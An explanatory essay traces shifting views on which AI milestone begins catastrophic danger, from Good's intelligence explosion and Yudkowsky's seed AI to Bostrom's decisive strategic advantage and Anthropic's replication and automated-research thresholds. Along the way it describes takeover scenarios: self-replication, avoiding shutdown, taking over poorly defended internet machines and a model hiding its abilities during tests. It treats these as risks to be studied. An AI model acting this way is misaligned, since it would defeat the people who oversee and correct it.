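# How views have shifted on which AI milestone begins catastrophic danger

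## What it means to locate the danger point

Since the 1960s, some people who study artificial intelligence have feared that it could cause a catastrophe from which humanity would not recover, but they have never agreed on when the danger would begin. Some expected it to start with a machine that could improve its own design. Others pointed to AI that would let one project dominate the world, to AI that changes the economy as deeply as industry once did, to AI that can copy itself and keep itself running, or to AI that can do the work of AI researchers. Each answer was prominent for a time, and AI companies have written the more recent ones into their safety policies.

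One of these changes took only thirteen months. In September 2023 Anthropic (2023), the company that develops the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of public commitments about when it would strengthen its safeguards or pause. Under that policy, early signs of *autonomous replication*, an AI's ability to obtain money and computers and keep copies of itself running without human help, were enough to call for the next level of safeguards. The October 2024 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), instead made replication a "checkpoint" that would prompt further testing, and added the ability to automate AI research as a new trigger. The company's staff had changed their view of how early replication called for stronger protection, though nobody there claimed that a self-copying AI was harmless.

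### Danger point and milestone

The *danger point* is the stage of AI progress at which an unrecoverable catastrophe first becomes possible. A *milestone* is a describable stage of AI progress that someone has proposed as the danger point or as a warning of it. Nobody has observed the danger point, so every milestone is a guess. Anthropic acknowledged this difficulty in 2023, when it compared its work on "AI safety levels" to "building the airplane while flying it". It had modelled these levels on the US government's biosafety levels, the rules for handling dangerous germs. The strictest biosafety rules cover pathogens that exist today, but the higher AI levels cover systems that nobody has built.

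The definition refers to a stage of AI progress rather than a particular model for two reasons. First, how much harm a model can do depends on the defences around it. In a footnote to its 2023 policy, Anthropic allowed that a model might later need weaker safeguards if defences against national security threats improved or dangerous information became easier to find anyway. Second, the danger depends on what other developers do. This is a central theme of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which is based on the view that the overall risk comes from the actions of many developers, so one careful company can't contain it alone. The danger point therefore applies to the world as a whole, and the first developer to reach it may not be one that was watching for it.

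### Start, point of no return and warning sign

When writers name a milestone, they may mean the start of a dangerous process, the point when nobody can stop it any longer, or an earlier warning sign chosen because it can be tested for. They often don't distinguish between the three. In an epidemic, for example, the dangerous process starts when a virus begins to pass from person to person, and it goes out of control when there are more cases than health workers can trace and isolate. Before either happens, a laboratory can check whether a bird virus has picked up mutations that help it bind to human cells. A positive result harms nobody, but it gives health officials a reason to prepare.

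All three appear in the passages on autonomous replication in Anthropic's 2023 policy. The warning sign was a model passing at least half of a set of tasks that were simpler precursors to replication, with nobody trying to stop it. This would trigger the next level of safeguards. Anthropic thought such a model unlikely to persist in the real world, or to get past even simple measures against the theft of its own weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that make up the model). The dangerous process would start one level up, with a model "unambiguously capable" of copying itself, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown indefinitely, though people could still stop it with a focused effort. Anthropic called this definition an early guess. The point of no return came higher still, with systems that could survive in the long term against "concerted human resistance". Anthropic did not try to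 define this level further.

The trigger that Anthropic withdrew in 2024 was therefore a warning sign. Removing it did not settle at what point replication itself would become dangerous.

The distinction is harder to maintain for *automated AI research*, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers and engineers, either entirely or enough to speed up AI progress greatly. Under the July 2026 policy, Anthropic counts its threshold for automated research as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. The company added that the threshold "is intended to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", meaning the start of a process in which an AI improves AI design and the improved AI is then better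 at improving it further.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, called the same threshold an "early warning threshold". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The two descriptions are compatible, since the start of a process can be a warning of what comes later in it. But a member of the public who hears only that a company has crossed a threshold can't tell whether the danger has begun.

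On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated, in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock-market listing, that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Twenty days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could not yet build its successors without human intervention, though it might be able to in the near future. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, to keep self-improvement from "accelerating out of control". Amodei therefore treated the loss of control as a future event that the company could delay, even though by its own account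 it had already met the threshold meant to capture the onset.

A well-chosen warning sign should come before the danger point. The point of no return comes at the danger point or after it, because a catastrophe must be possible before it can be unavoidable. The gap between the two depends on how fast the dangerous process moves. If it took years, people would have many chances to interrupt it before the point of no return, but if it took days, the two points would be nearly the same moment. Researchers use the word *takeoff* for the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond humans, and someone who expects a fast takeoff has little reason to separate its beginning from its end.

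### Catastrophic risk and capability thresholds

A *catastrophic risk* from AI is a chance that it will cause harm on an enormous scale. The scale meant by the term has varied, even within one company. In 2023 Anthropic meant devastation, on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. The company noted that the worst cases could be far worse. By 2026 it was using the term for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or a "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

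This difference affects what people can infer about the danger point from a threshold. A disaster that killed several thousand people would be terrible, but societies have recovered from disasters of that size. The danger point concerns catastrophes from which they could not recover. A company may therefore have good reason to prepare for a catastrophic risk in the 2023 sense well before AI reaches the danger point.

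A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, written into a developer's safety policy, that calls for stronger safeguards or a stronger case for safety. In 2024 Anthropic defined it as a level, fixed in advance, that indicates a meaningful increase in risk under existing safeguards and a need to upgrade them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares the three detailed policies that existed in November 2024. Other developers have set their thresholds differently. Google DeepMind identified the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then set each "critical capability level" at the minimal set of abilities a model would need to follow one. OpenAI graded each category of risk from "low" to "critical". It would release only models that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing only models that scored "high" or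 below.

A capability threshold thus depends on safeguards as much as on danger, because it marks the point at which the developer judges that its current protections are no longer enough. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies similarly agreed to set out the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated".

Developers also set their tests to trigger below the thresholds, so that they get a warning before a model reaches one. In 2023 Anthropic defined this gap in terms of "effective compute", roughly the computing power that training a model would have taken without any improvement in training techniques. The company would test its models each time effective compute had grown fourfold, and it aimed to make the tests trigger at about one sixth of the level that worried it. A model that just missed triggering one test would then be at only about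 two thirds of that level by the next, so in theory no model could reach it between tests.

The buffer calculation works only if the company knows where the worrying level is. In 2024 Anthropic dropped its fixed sixfold buffer because it judged that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict confidently how large a buffer it needed.

### Why the location matters

Engineers usually make things safe by finding out why something failed and fixing the fault in the next version. In 2023 Anthropic planned to handle a serious mistake in its own testing in much this way. If a model turned out to have passed the next danger level during training, staff would immediately lock down access to its weights. The chief executive and the head of information security, among others, would meet to decide whether to delete the weights. The company would then conduct a detailed post-mortem and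 revise its policy to make a repeat less likely.

Every step of this procedure assumes that people can still carry it out. That is true before the danger point, almost by definition, because any failure there is recoverable, but it may not be true afterward. A system able to resist shutdown might stop people from locking down its weights. Anthropic also foresaw that a more advanced model with its own goals might know enough to hide its abilities during some tests, in which case the post-mortem would start from false evidence. Some failures past the danger point might still be small enough to study and correct, but a single unrecoverable one would end people's ability to learn from failures.

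The location of the danger point matters most to anyone who hopes to make advanced AI safe by studying weaker systems first. That approach works only if lessons from the weaker systems carry over to the stronger ones and the learning takes place before the danger point. Nobody can check the second condition without some idea of where the point lies. A researcher who places it too late may keep experimenting after the experiments have stopped being safe, while a developer who places it too early might halt work on systems that are still harmless and informative, or spend its effort guarding against the wrong ability. Anthropic allowed for placing it too early in 2023, when it planned to write new tests whenever an alarm turned out to be overly cautious.

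A developer's guess about which abilities deserve attention can now become part of what a government requires of a whole industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, links company safety frameworks to California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

### Five milestones

The oldest proposal comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described a machine that could design machines better than itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, later developed the idea around what he called *seed AI*, an initial AI, perhaps weak, built to redesign and improve itself. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea of a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, both then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy,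 worked with *transformative AI*, AI with effects comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Tests for autonomous replication came largely from the researcher Paul Christiano and from ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, and Anthropic consulted both on its first policy. Automated AI research has no single champion, but by late 2024 it appeared in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

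| Milestone | Most prominent | Main proponents | Kind of thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed AI and recursive self-improvement | 1965 to 2013 | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky | A process |
| Decisive strategic advantage | From 2014 | Nick Bostrom | A position of power |
| Transformative AI | 2016 to 2022 | Holden Karnofsky, Ajeya Cotra | An effect on society |
| Autonomous replication | 2023 to 2025 | Paul Christiano, ARC Evals (now METR) | An ability to survive alone |
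| Automated AI research | 2024 to 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, METR | An ability to do research |

Company policies also contain thresholds for help with biological weapons and for cyberattacks, but those mostly concern what people might do with AI as a tool. The five milestones above concern the stage at which AI itself, or a group that controls it, might become impossible to correct.

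The five are different kinds of thing, so a person can hold several of them at once without contradiction. An AI that can do research could set off a process of self-improvement, which could give one project a position of power. The dates show when each idea was most prominent, and the earlier ideas never disappeared. Anthropic's 2026 policy has four capability thresholds, and autonomous replication is not among them. Yet its threshold for automated research is meant to catch the start of recursive self-improvement, which Good described in 1965. One reason the company gives for concern is that fast progress in fields such as weapons development and AI could bring "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power", a worry close to the one Bostrom raised in 2014.

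## Seed AI and recursive self-improvement, 1965 to 2013

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, and by 1962 he was giving talks about machines cleverer than any person. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an *ultraintelligent machine* as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would do it better than any person. It could design machines better than itself, and those could design better ones in turn. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

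Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He gave this condition only half a sentence because he was mostly hopeful. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He borrowed an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and suggested valuing the machine at a million times that, but added that "the sign is uncertain". He thought the machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or might make humanity redundant.

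In Good's version, the danger begins with a machine that outdoes people at everything. But his argument depends only on the machine's ability to design machines, which it could have while being hopeless at poetry or politics. Good also did not address the size of each improvement. Suppose a machine designs a slightly better successor, but the next improvement takes twice as much effort and the one after that four times as much. Each machine would be better than the last, as Good predicted, but no intelligence explosion would follow.

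Good's only support on this point was a guess about cost. In August 1962 B. V. Bowden had told British television viewers that nobody should bother to build a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good granted that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the money. If he was right, people would get very little warning, because the human-level machine would be too expensive to build for its own sake and the ultraintelligent one might start an intelligence explosion.

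Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, a forecast that the writer Vernor Vinge quoted in *Technological Singularity*. The forecast was wrong, but the argument does not depend on the date.

### Yudkowsky's seed AI

Good's intelligence explosion begins only after a machine surpasses people. Eliezer Yudkowsky dropped that requirement. He coined the term *seed AI* and used it in the title of the 2001 document *General Intelligence and Seed AI*. The entry *Seed AI* on LessWrong, a discussion site where he published much of his work, defines it as an artificial general intelligence (an AI that can handle a wide range of tasks) that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human help. The program could start with minimal intelligence and reach or exceed human level over many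 rounds of rewriting.

The danger therefore begins when a program can change its own code in ways that make it better at making such changes. A program might be able to do this long before it could pass a school exam. The AI Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, lists a further requirement, that the AI stay stable and keep its original goals while it changes itself. A program that could not do this might still become more capable, but its makers could not predict what it would do.

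Seven years later, Yudkowsky's (2008) book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* gave recursive self-improvement as the obvious reason why an AI might gain intelligence extremely fast. As the AI becomes smarter, it gets better at writing the internal functions of an AI, so it can rewrite its own and become smarter again. In this account, skill at designing minds drives the whole process, whereas Good had treated it as one of many things the machine would do better than people.

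A draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006), helps to explain why he did not expect progress to pause at the human level. He wrote that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein, which people think of as enormous, is a small dot on a scale that runs from amoeba to human. An AI that climbed this scale at a steady pace would look stupid for most of the climb and then pass through the whole human range quickly.

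Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, reviewed the evidence for the claim that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion "could destroy everything we value" while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. Whether an explosion is catastrophic depends on the AI's goals and on whether people can still correct it. If the explosion is fast, people have to settle both before it begins.

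### A threshold in returns

How far an AI can improve itself depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Suppose an AI makes an improvement to itself worth one unit of ability, and this makes possible a further improvement worth k units, which makes possible another worth k², and so on. The total gain is 1 + k + k² + k³ + …, which approaches 1/(1−k) if k is less than 1. The total is twice the original gain when k is 0.5 and ten times when k is 0.9. When k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

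| Value of k | Total after 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 3 | 10 | 50 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 1,164 | No limit |

After three rounds, an observer would struggle to tell an AI with a k of 0.9 from one with a k of 1.1. After fifty rounds, the second has gained more than a hundred times as much as the first.

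The letter k comes from nuclear physics. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the problem with the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in a rackets court at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. In a pile of uranium, each neutron can split atoms that release more neutrons, and k is the average number of new neutrons that result from one. Fermi's team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in stages. Each time, the neutron level rose and then settled at a higher value, as the total in the calculation does when k is below 1. Then Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that the level would keep climbing. With k at 1.0006, the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

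The reaction was slow enough to control because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. Without them, k was 0.9946. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second. A k above 1 means that the process will grow, but the time each round takes determines whether anybody can stop it.

Yudkowsky said he did not mean this as an argument by analogy, and pointed out that the AI case is harder because a rational AI would look for ways around an obstacle, whereas a heap of uranium does not try to push the control rod back out. Fermi also understood neutrons well enough to calculate in advance which layer of bricks would make the pile critical, but nobody understood thinking well enough to do the same for an AI.

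On this view, danger begins when the returns on self-improvement cross a threshold, k = 1, and the AI need not gain any particular skill at that point. The value of k depends on how good the AI is at finding improvements and on how hard the remaining improvements are to find. Testing an AI's abilities roughly measures the first but not the second. An AI that writes excellent software could still have a k of 0.5 if people had already found the easy improvements to its design. An AI that fails at most human tasks could have a k above 1 if its design was crude and it happened to be good at refining it. More computers could also push k past 1 without the AI learning anything new.

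Hardware speed is no better guide to when human-level AI will arrive. Yudkowsky recalled that the roboticist Hans Moravec had calculated in 1988 how fast a computer must be to match the human brain. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, several years ahead of Moravec's forecast, but did not bring human-level AI.

The calculation is much simpler than reality. A real k would change as the AI improved, rising if a smarter AI found better ideas and falling if it used up the easy ones. Physical limits would also stop any real process from growing forever. A k below 1 is not always safe either. If the first improvement were already large, a total ten times that size might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom's 2014 model of growth also weighed effort against difficulty.

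### The debate with Robin Hanson

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in a long series of blog posts. Both expected AI to transform the world, but they disagreed about whether one project could pull far ahead of everybody else by improving itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for a sudden takeoff.

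Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to keep its improvements to itself and use them only to make better tools, until its costs are so low that it can burst out and "take over the world". Tools often help people improve other tools, and sometimes a set of tools improves especially quickly because each one helps with the rest. These bursts usually run out, and Hanson counted no more than three in human history that were big and long enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool's plan had even a tiny chance.

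The nearest real case to recursive self-improvement that Hanson knew of was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers would be unusually good at helping people to improve computers. Engelbart put together a skilled team to do this, and in 1968 they gave a demonstration that introduced the public to the computer mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Yet the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that a few more key ideas would have saved it. He argued that most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which build up across a large community of people who make and use them. He asked why a small team of AIs, or a single one, should do better than Engelbart.

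Hanson then listed what widens or narrows one competitor's lead over the others. A lead grows when success brings more resources for the next round, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks when rivals can see and copy each other's work, share standards or buy from one another. The earliest form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, but farming and industry left much more room for latecomers. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily, and he thought this was a good sign for the future.

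Yudkowsky accepted the factors on the list but wanted to add what he called "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes something it can use to produce more. He thought this largely explained why human brains took over the planet and Engelbart did not. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the term and did not see why AIs would gain more from earlier successes than human teams with tools.

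Yudkowsky argued that an AI would differ from Engelbart, who could improve his tools but not his brain. His 2013 report made the broader point that people have built on agriculture, science and computers over thousands of years without using the gains to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could do the equivalent, so he expected its growth to be much steeper than anything in human history.

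Yudkowsky's post "Hard Takeoff" compared recursive self-improvement to interest on a bond. If the bondholder spends the interest, total earnings grow linearly, y = mt, where m is the yearly interest and t is time. If the bondholder reinvests it, earnings grow exponentially, dy/dt = my. Yudkowsky argued that when an AI uses its intelligence to improve itself, the process should either peter out or explode. A gentle takeoff would need a law of diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought unlikely.

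Growth of the form dy/dt = my can have any speed, so the equation alone doesn't imply an explosion. If m is 0.7 per day, y doubles every day, and if m is 0.07 per year, it doubles about every ten years. An explosion requires the growth rate itself to rise as the AI improves, with nothing outside the AI holding it back. An AI that had to wait for chip factories or slow experiments might improve only as fast as they allowed, however clever it was. Yudkowsky did not claim that his formulas were literally right, and he said that nobody could predict the course of a hard takeoff with this kind of mathematics.

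The same post weakens the case for treating self-improvement as the single danger point. Yudkowsky called it the biggest factor in a sudden jump but "nowhere near being the only such factor". He noted that human intelligence was a break with the past, though no brain had redesigned itself to produce it. An AI's abilities might also leap when the last of several necessary parts was added, or when a slowly improving AI suddenly gained many more computers. He imagined an AI that needed fifty years to carry out the changes it planned, so it took over poorly defended machines across the internet. Even if 10,000 times as much computing power made it only ten times faster, fifty years of work would take five, and each new improvement would then run on far more hardware. A jump could also come from hardware that people already had but did not know how to use for thinking.

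An observer who watched only for self-improvement would miss several of these. Yudkowsky did expect the real explosion to come with a specific ability, which was to understand AI theory as researchers do, well enough to rewrite the standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. People could recognise this ability, and might have years of warning as AIs came closer to it. But he allowed that an AI might reach it through a cascade that had started at a more primitive level, in which case the visible sign would appear in the middle of the process.

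Hanson also expected rapid change, having predicted that the world economy might double in a month to a year once AI was part of it. But he expected the gains to be spread across many firms and tools, so there would be no single laboratory or moment on which to focus safeguards.

Hanson and Yudkowsky could not settle the matter because they disagreed about which past events counted as evidence. Hanson's cases all involved people whose brains stayed the same, so Yudkowsky could always reply that they lacked the one feature that mattered. But he had no past case that included it. Engelbart's failure is good evidence that better tools alone don't let a small team pull far ahead of the rest of the world, but it is much weaker evidence about a machine that can redesign its own mind.

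### Looking for evidence

By 2013 Yudkowsky wanted to state the disagreement in a way that evidence could inform. In his report he asked about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking ability an AI gains by using the ability it has to improve itself. He described three positions by their value of k, his measure of these returns.

With k below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". On many computing problems, each further step in performance takes a multiple of the computing power needed for the last. If AI design is like this, building an AI as brilliant as the mathematician John von Neumann would hardly matter, because millions of von Neumanns would achieve only slightly more than one.

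A k slightly above 1 gives an "intelligence combustion". The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, with clever people reinvesting their discoveries. In this scenario, AIs would gradually join the economy and speed up its growth, leaving people some chance to react. Yudkowsky described this as roughly Hanson's view, though Hanson had not confirmed that the description was fair.

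The "intelligence explosion" is the case where k is well above 1 and each round is short. Yudkowsky argued for it from human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it might have if each gain in intelligence were far harder than the one before. He admitted that this was "incredibly oversimplified" even as a summary of his own analysis.

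To choose between the three, he proposed that each side write down its assumptions as growth curves, which give the output for any amount of investment, and state which facts about the past would rule a curve out. His examples included the course of human evolution, the steady improvement of computer chips and the progress of chess programs. Researchers would then combine the remaining curves in one model and see what most of them predicted for an AI that improved itself.

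Yudkowsky wanted investigators to test each curve against known facts. For example, if steady gains in intelligence always require exponential growth in brain size, how can human brains be only a few times larger than those of chimpanzees? A curve that is inconsistent with this fact is doubtful. He believed that history already ruled out most of the regular curves that did not end in an intelligence explosion.

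A critic could accept the facts about brains and still deny that they tell us much about AI. Evolution changed brains by trial and error over millions of years, while an AI would be improving software that engineers had already worked on, so the easy gains might be gone. Yudkowsky did not expect a model to end the argument, since economists with far better data still disagree about inflation. He said he would gain little from a result that confirmed his view, because he already thought it very likely. He mainly hoped to make the case clearer to newcomers and to expose mistakes, including his own.

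He was more definite about where the threshold might lie, writing that Good's ultraintelligent machine was "far more than necessary". Natural selection could not write a computer science paper, he argued, yet it had produced human intelligence, so a process need not be clever to build something cleverer than itself. His range ran from an improved version of the programs that already optimised other programs to the equivalent of many copies of von Neumann running very fast. His median guess was somewhere in the middle, well short of a machine that surpassed people at everything.

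This range held systems that nobody would think of as superhuman, so he considered the chance that an ordinary research project might cross the line by accident. Researchers often built programs that searched more possibilities than any equally intelligent program before them, and none had set off an intelligence explosion. Laplace's rule of succession, a rule of thumb from probability, implies that the next one would be unlikely to. After a hundred safe advances, the rule would put the chance of an explosion at 1 in 102 for the next advance, but at about one half for at least one of the next hundred. The rule treats all the advances as equally risky, so it understates the danger if later systems are more capable than earlier ones.

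Yudkowsky thought new information might show whether growth near the human level would be fast and whether it would be smooth. He thought it also mattered how likely an AI below the human level was to set off an explosion, because the answer "tells us how early to worry", but he did not see how to find out. He expected that strong evidence would probably never be available on what AI projects look like just before they explode, or on what the best warning sign would be, so although he was the leading advocate of this danger point, he did not expect anyone to recognise it in advance.

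### Source code and trained networks

Seed AI meant software that could read and rewrite itself. This idea was still common when Yampolskiy surveyed the field in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015). He described recursive self-improvement as getting better at getting better, with most of a program's source code replaced from one generation to the next.

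The AI systems that later became powerful are instead neural networks, whose abilities lie in billions of trained weights rather than in handwritten code. The code that runs such a network is short, and rewriting it more readily makes the network faster or cheaper to run than smarter. The network cannot find the weights that do its reasoning and write better ones, because neither it nor its makers can read the weights that way. Getting a much better network usually requires training a new one, which takes computers, data and time.

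This makes each round of improvement longer. In Yudkowsky's explosion scenario, the AI can reinvest its gains at once, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. A network that improves AI by helping to train its successor has to wait for experiments and training, a delay roughly comparable to the one that kept Fermi's pile under control. Hanson's point about outside suppliers is also stronger here, since no model makes its own chips. But k can still be greater than 1, because networks can write better training code, choose better data and suggest better designs. Scientific American now describes the prospect of self-improvement in these terms, as AI systems applying their skills to "their own code, data and training processes".

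Good's version fits these systems better than Yudkowsky's. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a huge artificial neural network that would learn from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child learns from a teacher. His argument required only that machines design other machines, not that any machine rewrite itself. Companies returned to that form of the idea in 2024, when they began adding thresholds for automated AI research to their policies.

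Yudkowsky had also considered neural networks and was skeptical of them. In the 2006 draft he compared early hopes for networks trained by backpropagation, the method still in use today, to alchemy, because researchers expected intelligence from them without being able to say how it would arise. He also described a path to global catastrophe in which people build AI by accumulating methods that work, without deeply understanding the result, and wrongly believe that it will be friendly. His plan for a safe seed AI instead required the AI to prove that each change to itself kept its goals intact, and he accepted that this would slow it down relative to less careful rivals. Such a proof needs a precise description of the AI's goals, and nobody can yet extract one from a trained network's weights.

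## Decisive strategic advantage, 2014

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about whether an AI could improve itself fast enough to leave everyone else behind. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, split this into two questions. He devoted one chapter to how quickly a machine would go from human-level intelligence to something far greater, and the next to whether the project that built it could then dominate the world. The book reached many people who had never heard of seed AI. According to Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Bill Gates and Elon Musk both recommended it, and Musk gave $10 million to AI safety research.

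### The growth equation and the crossover

Bostrom wrote the growth of an AI's intelligence as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system. *Recalcitrance* is the difficulty of making further gains. Bostrom called the equation "merely qualitative" because nobody had settled how to measure intelligence, effort or difficulty.

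The effort to improve an AI can come from the AI itself, the project building it, or the rest of the world, such as chip makers producing faster computers. The *crossover* is the point beyond which the AI's own work drives most of its further improvement. Before the crossover, people do most of the work, so a cleverer AI does little to speed up progress. Afterwards, each gain in ability adds substantially to the effort behind the next one.

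If the difficulty stays constant and the AI supplies all the effort, its intelligence grows exponentially, like the reinvested interest in Yudkowsky's comparison. Bostrom also worked through a case where the difficulty falls. Suppose that a steady outside effort, c, doubles an AI's ability every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of computer hardware and software together. Steady effort can produce steady doubling only if gains become easier as the AI improves, with recalcitrance equal to 1/I when ability is I. At the crossover the AI's own effort equals the outside effort, and from then on

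dI/dt = (c + I) × I

The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18, and later ones come faster still.

| Months after the crossover | Ability compared with the crossover |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 7.5 | 2 |
| 12.2 | 4 |
| 14.9 | 8 |
| Just under 18 | 1,000 |

The formula gives infinite ability at 18 months. Bostrom offered the curve only as an illustration and pointed out that physical limits would intervene before then. Recalcitrance could also rise after the crossover, in which case an AI might do most of the work of improving itself and still improve slowly.

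### How long a takeoff lasts

Bostrom defined a takeoff as the period from when a machine matches the general intellectual ability of a typical adult until it vastly exceeds the combined ability of all humanity. He sorted takeoffs by how much time they leave people to respond. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, long enough to train new experts, negotiate treaties and try one approach after another. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, so governments could use existing institutions but would struggle to build new ones. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, and in that case, he wrote, "humanity's fate essentially depends on preparations previously put in place".

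Bostrom thought a slow takeoff improbable but did not rule it out. He expected more effort to go into improving AI once a machine reached human level, because the machine would attract money and researchers and might later do the research itself. He thought improvement might also get easier at about the same time. The project might be able to buy far more computers than it had needed so far, and a program that ran on an ordinary PC could be scaled up thousands of times for a million dollars. Written knowledge might be another untapped resource. Bostrom imagined that an AI with a ten-year-old's reading comprehension, but reading at machine speed, could master everything in the Library of Congress within a few weeks.

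In *Superintelligence 6* (2014), the researcher Katja Grace led a weekly online reading group's discussion of this chapter. She laid out Bostrom's argument in ten steps, adding the assumptions it seemed to need, and said she did not think it held. She considered the most disputable step to be the claim that the burst of progress at human level would either cause explosive growth on its own or carry the AI to a nearby crossover. She used Google to show how far off a crossover might be. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spent about 0.5% of their working time on searches, they would save 0.05% of their time and make the next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. Google would have to supply nearly everything its staff used before such gains fed back strongly.

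Participants in the discussion also doubted that a human-level AI would find so many unused resources. One asked why a machine that could read extremely fast would not already have read most of the internet on its way to human level. Developers trained language models on a large share of the public internet while the models were still far below people at most tasks, which supports this objection.

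Another participant wanted numbers for how much Bostrom expected effort to grow and where he thought the crossover lay. Effort would probably rise as people became interested, but interest in other technologies rises all the time without any one project growing large enough to rival the rest of the world. The participant found the arguments "too qualitative to infer that anything particularly unusual would happen". This criticized Bostrom's case without claiming he was wrong, but it is a serious objection for anyone trying to locate the danger point, because the equation is consistent with a crossover either one year or thirty years after human level.

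To quantify one part of the argument, Grace compared public funding for renewable energy with progress in the technology. Funding rose steeply around 1980, but she found "surprisingly little relationship" between the two. This is weak evidence about AI, since she looked at one field and did not investigate why the curves differed. Brundage also reported that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thought AI research might one day hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity. The result would resemble Yudkowsky's "fizzle", perhaps with computers about as smart as people but with quick access to far more knowledge.

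### Power over everyone else

Bostrom's second question was whether one project would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, which he defined as "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A project might choose not to use this advantage, but one that used it to suppress its competitors could create what Bostrom called a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the global level.

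An AI's makers could in principle find the crossover by tracking how much of the improvement the AI was responsible for, but finding a decisive strategic advantage requires comparing a project's power with everyone else's. If ten companies all passed the crossover in the same month, each would have an AI that was rapidly improving itself, and possibly none could dominate the others.

An advantage could also arise without any crossover. The next week's discussion, Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), included a participant's suggestion that the United States might have held a decisive strategic advantage when it alone had atomic bombs. Another participant replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Grace added that even if domination was possible, the United States was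 a large part of the world, and a small group would have found it much harder. It is still unclear whether the advantage was decisive, even though historians know roughly how many bombs each side had.

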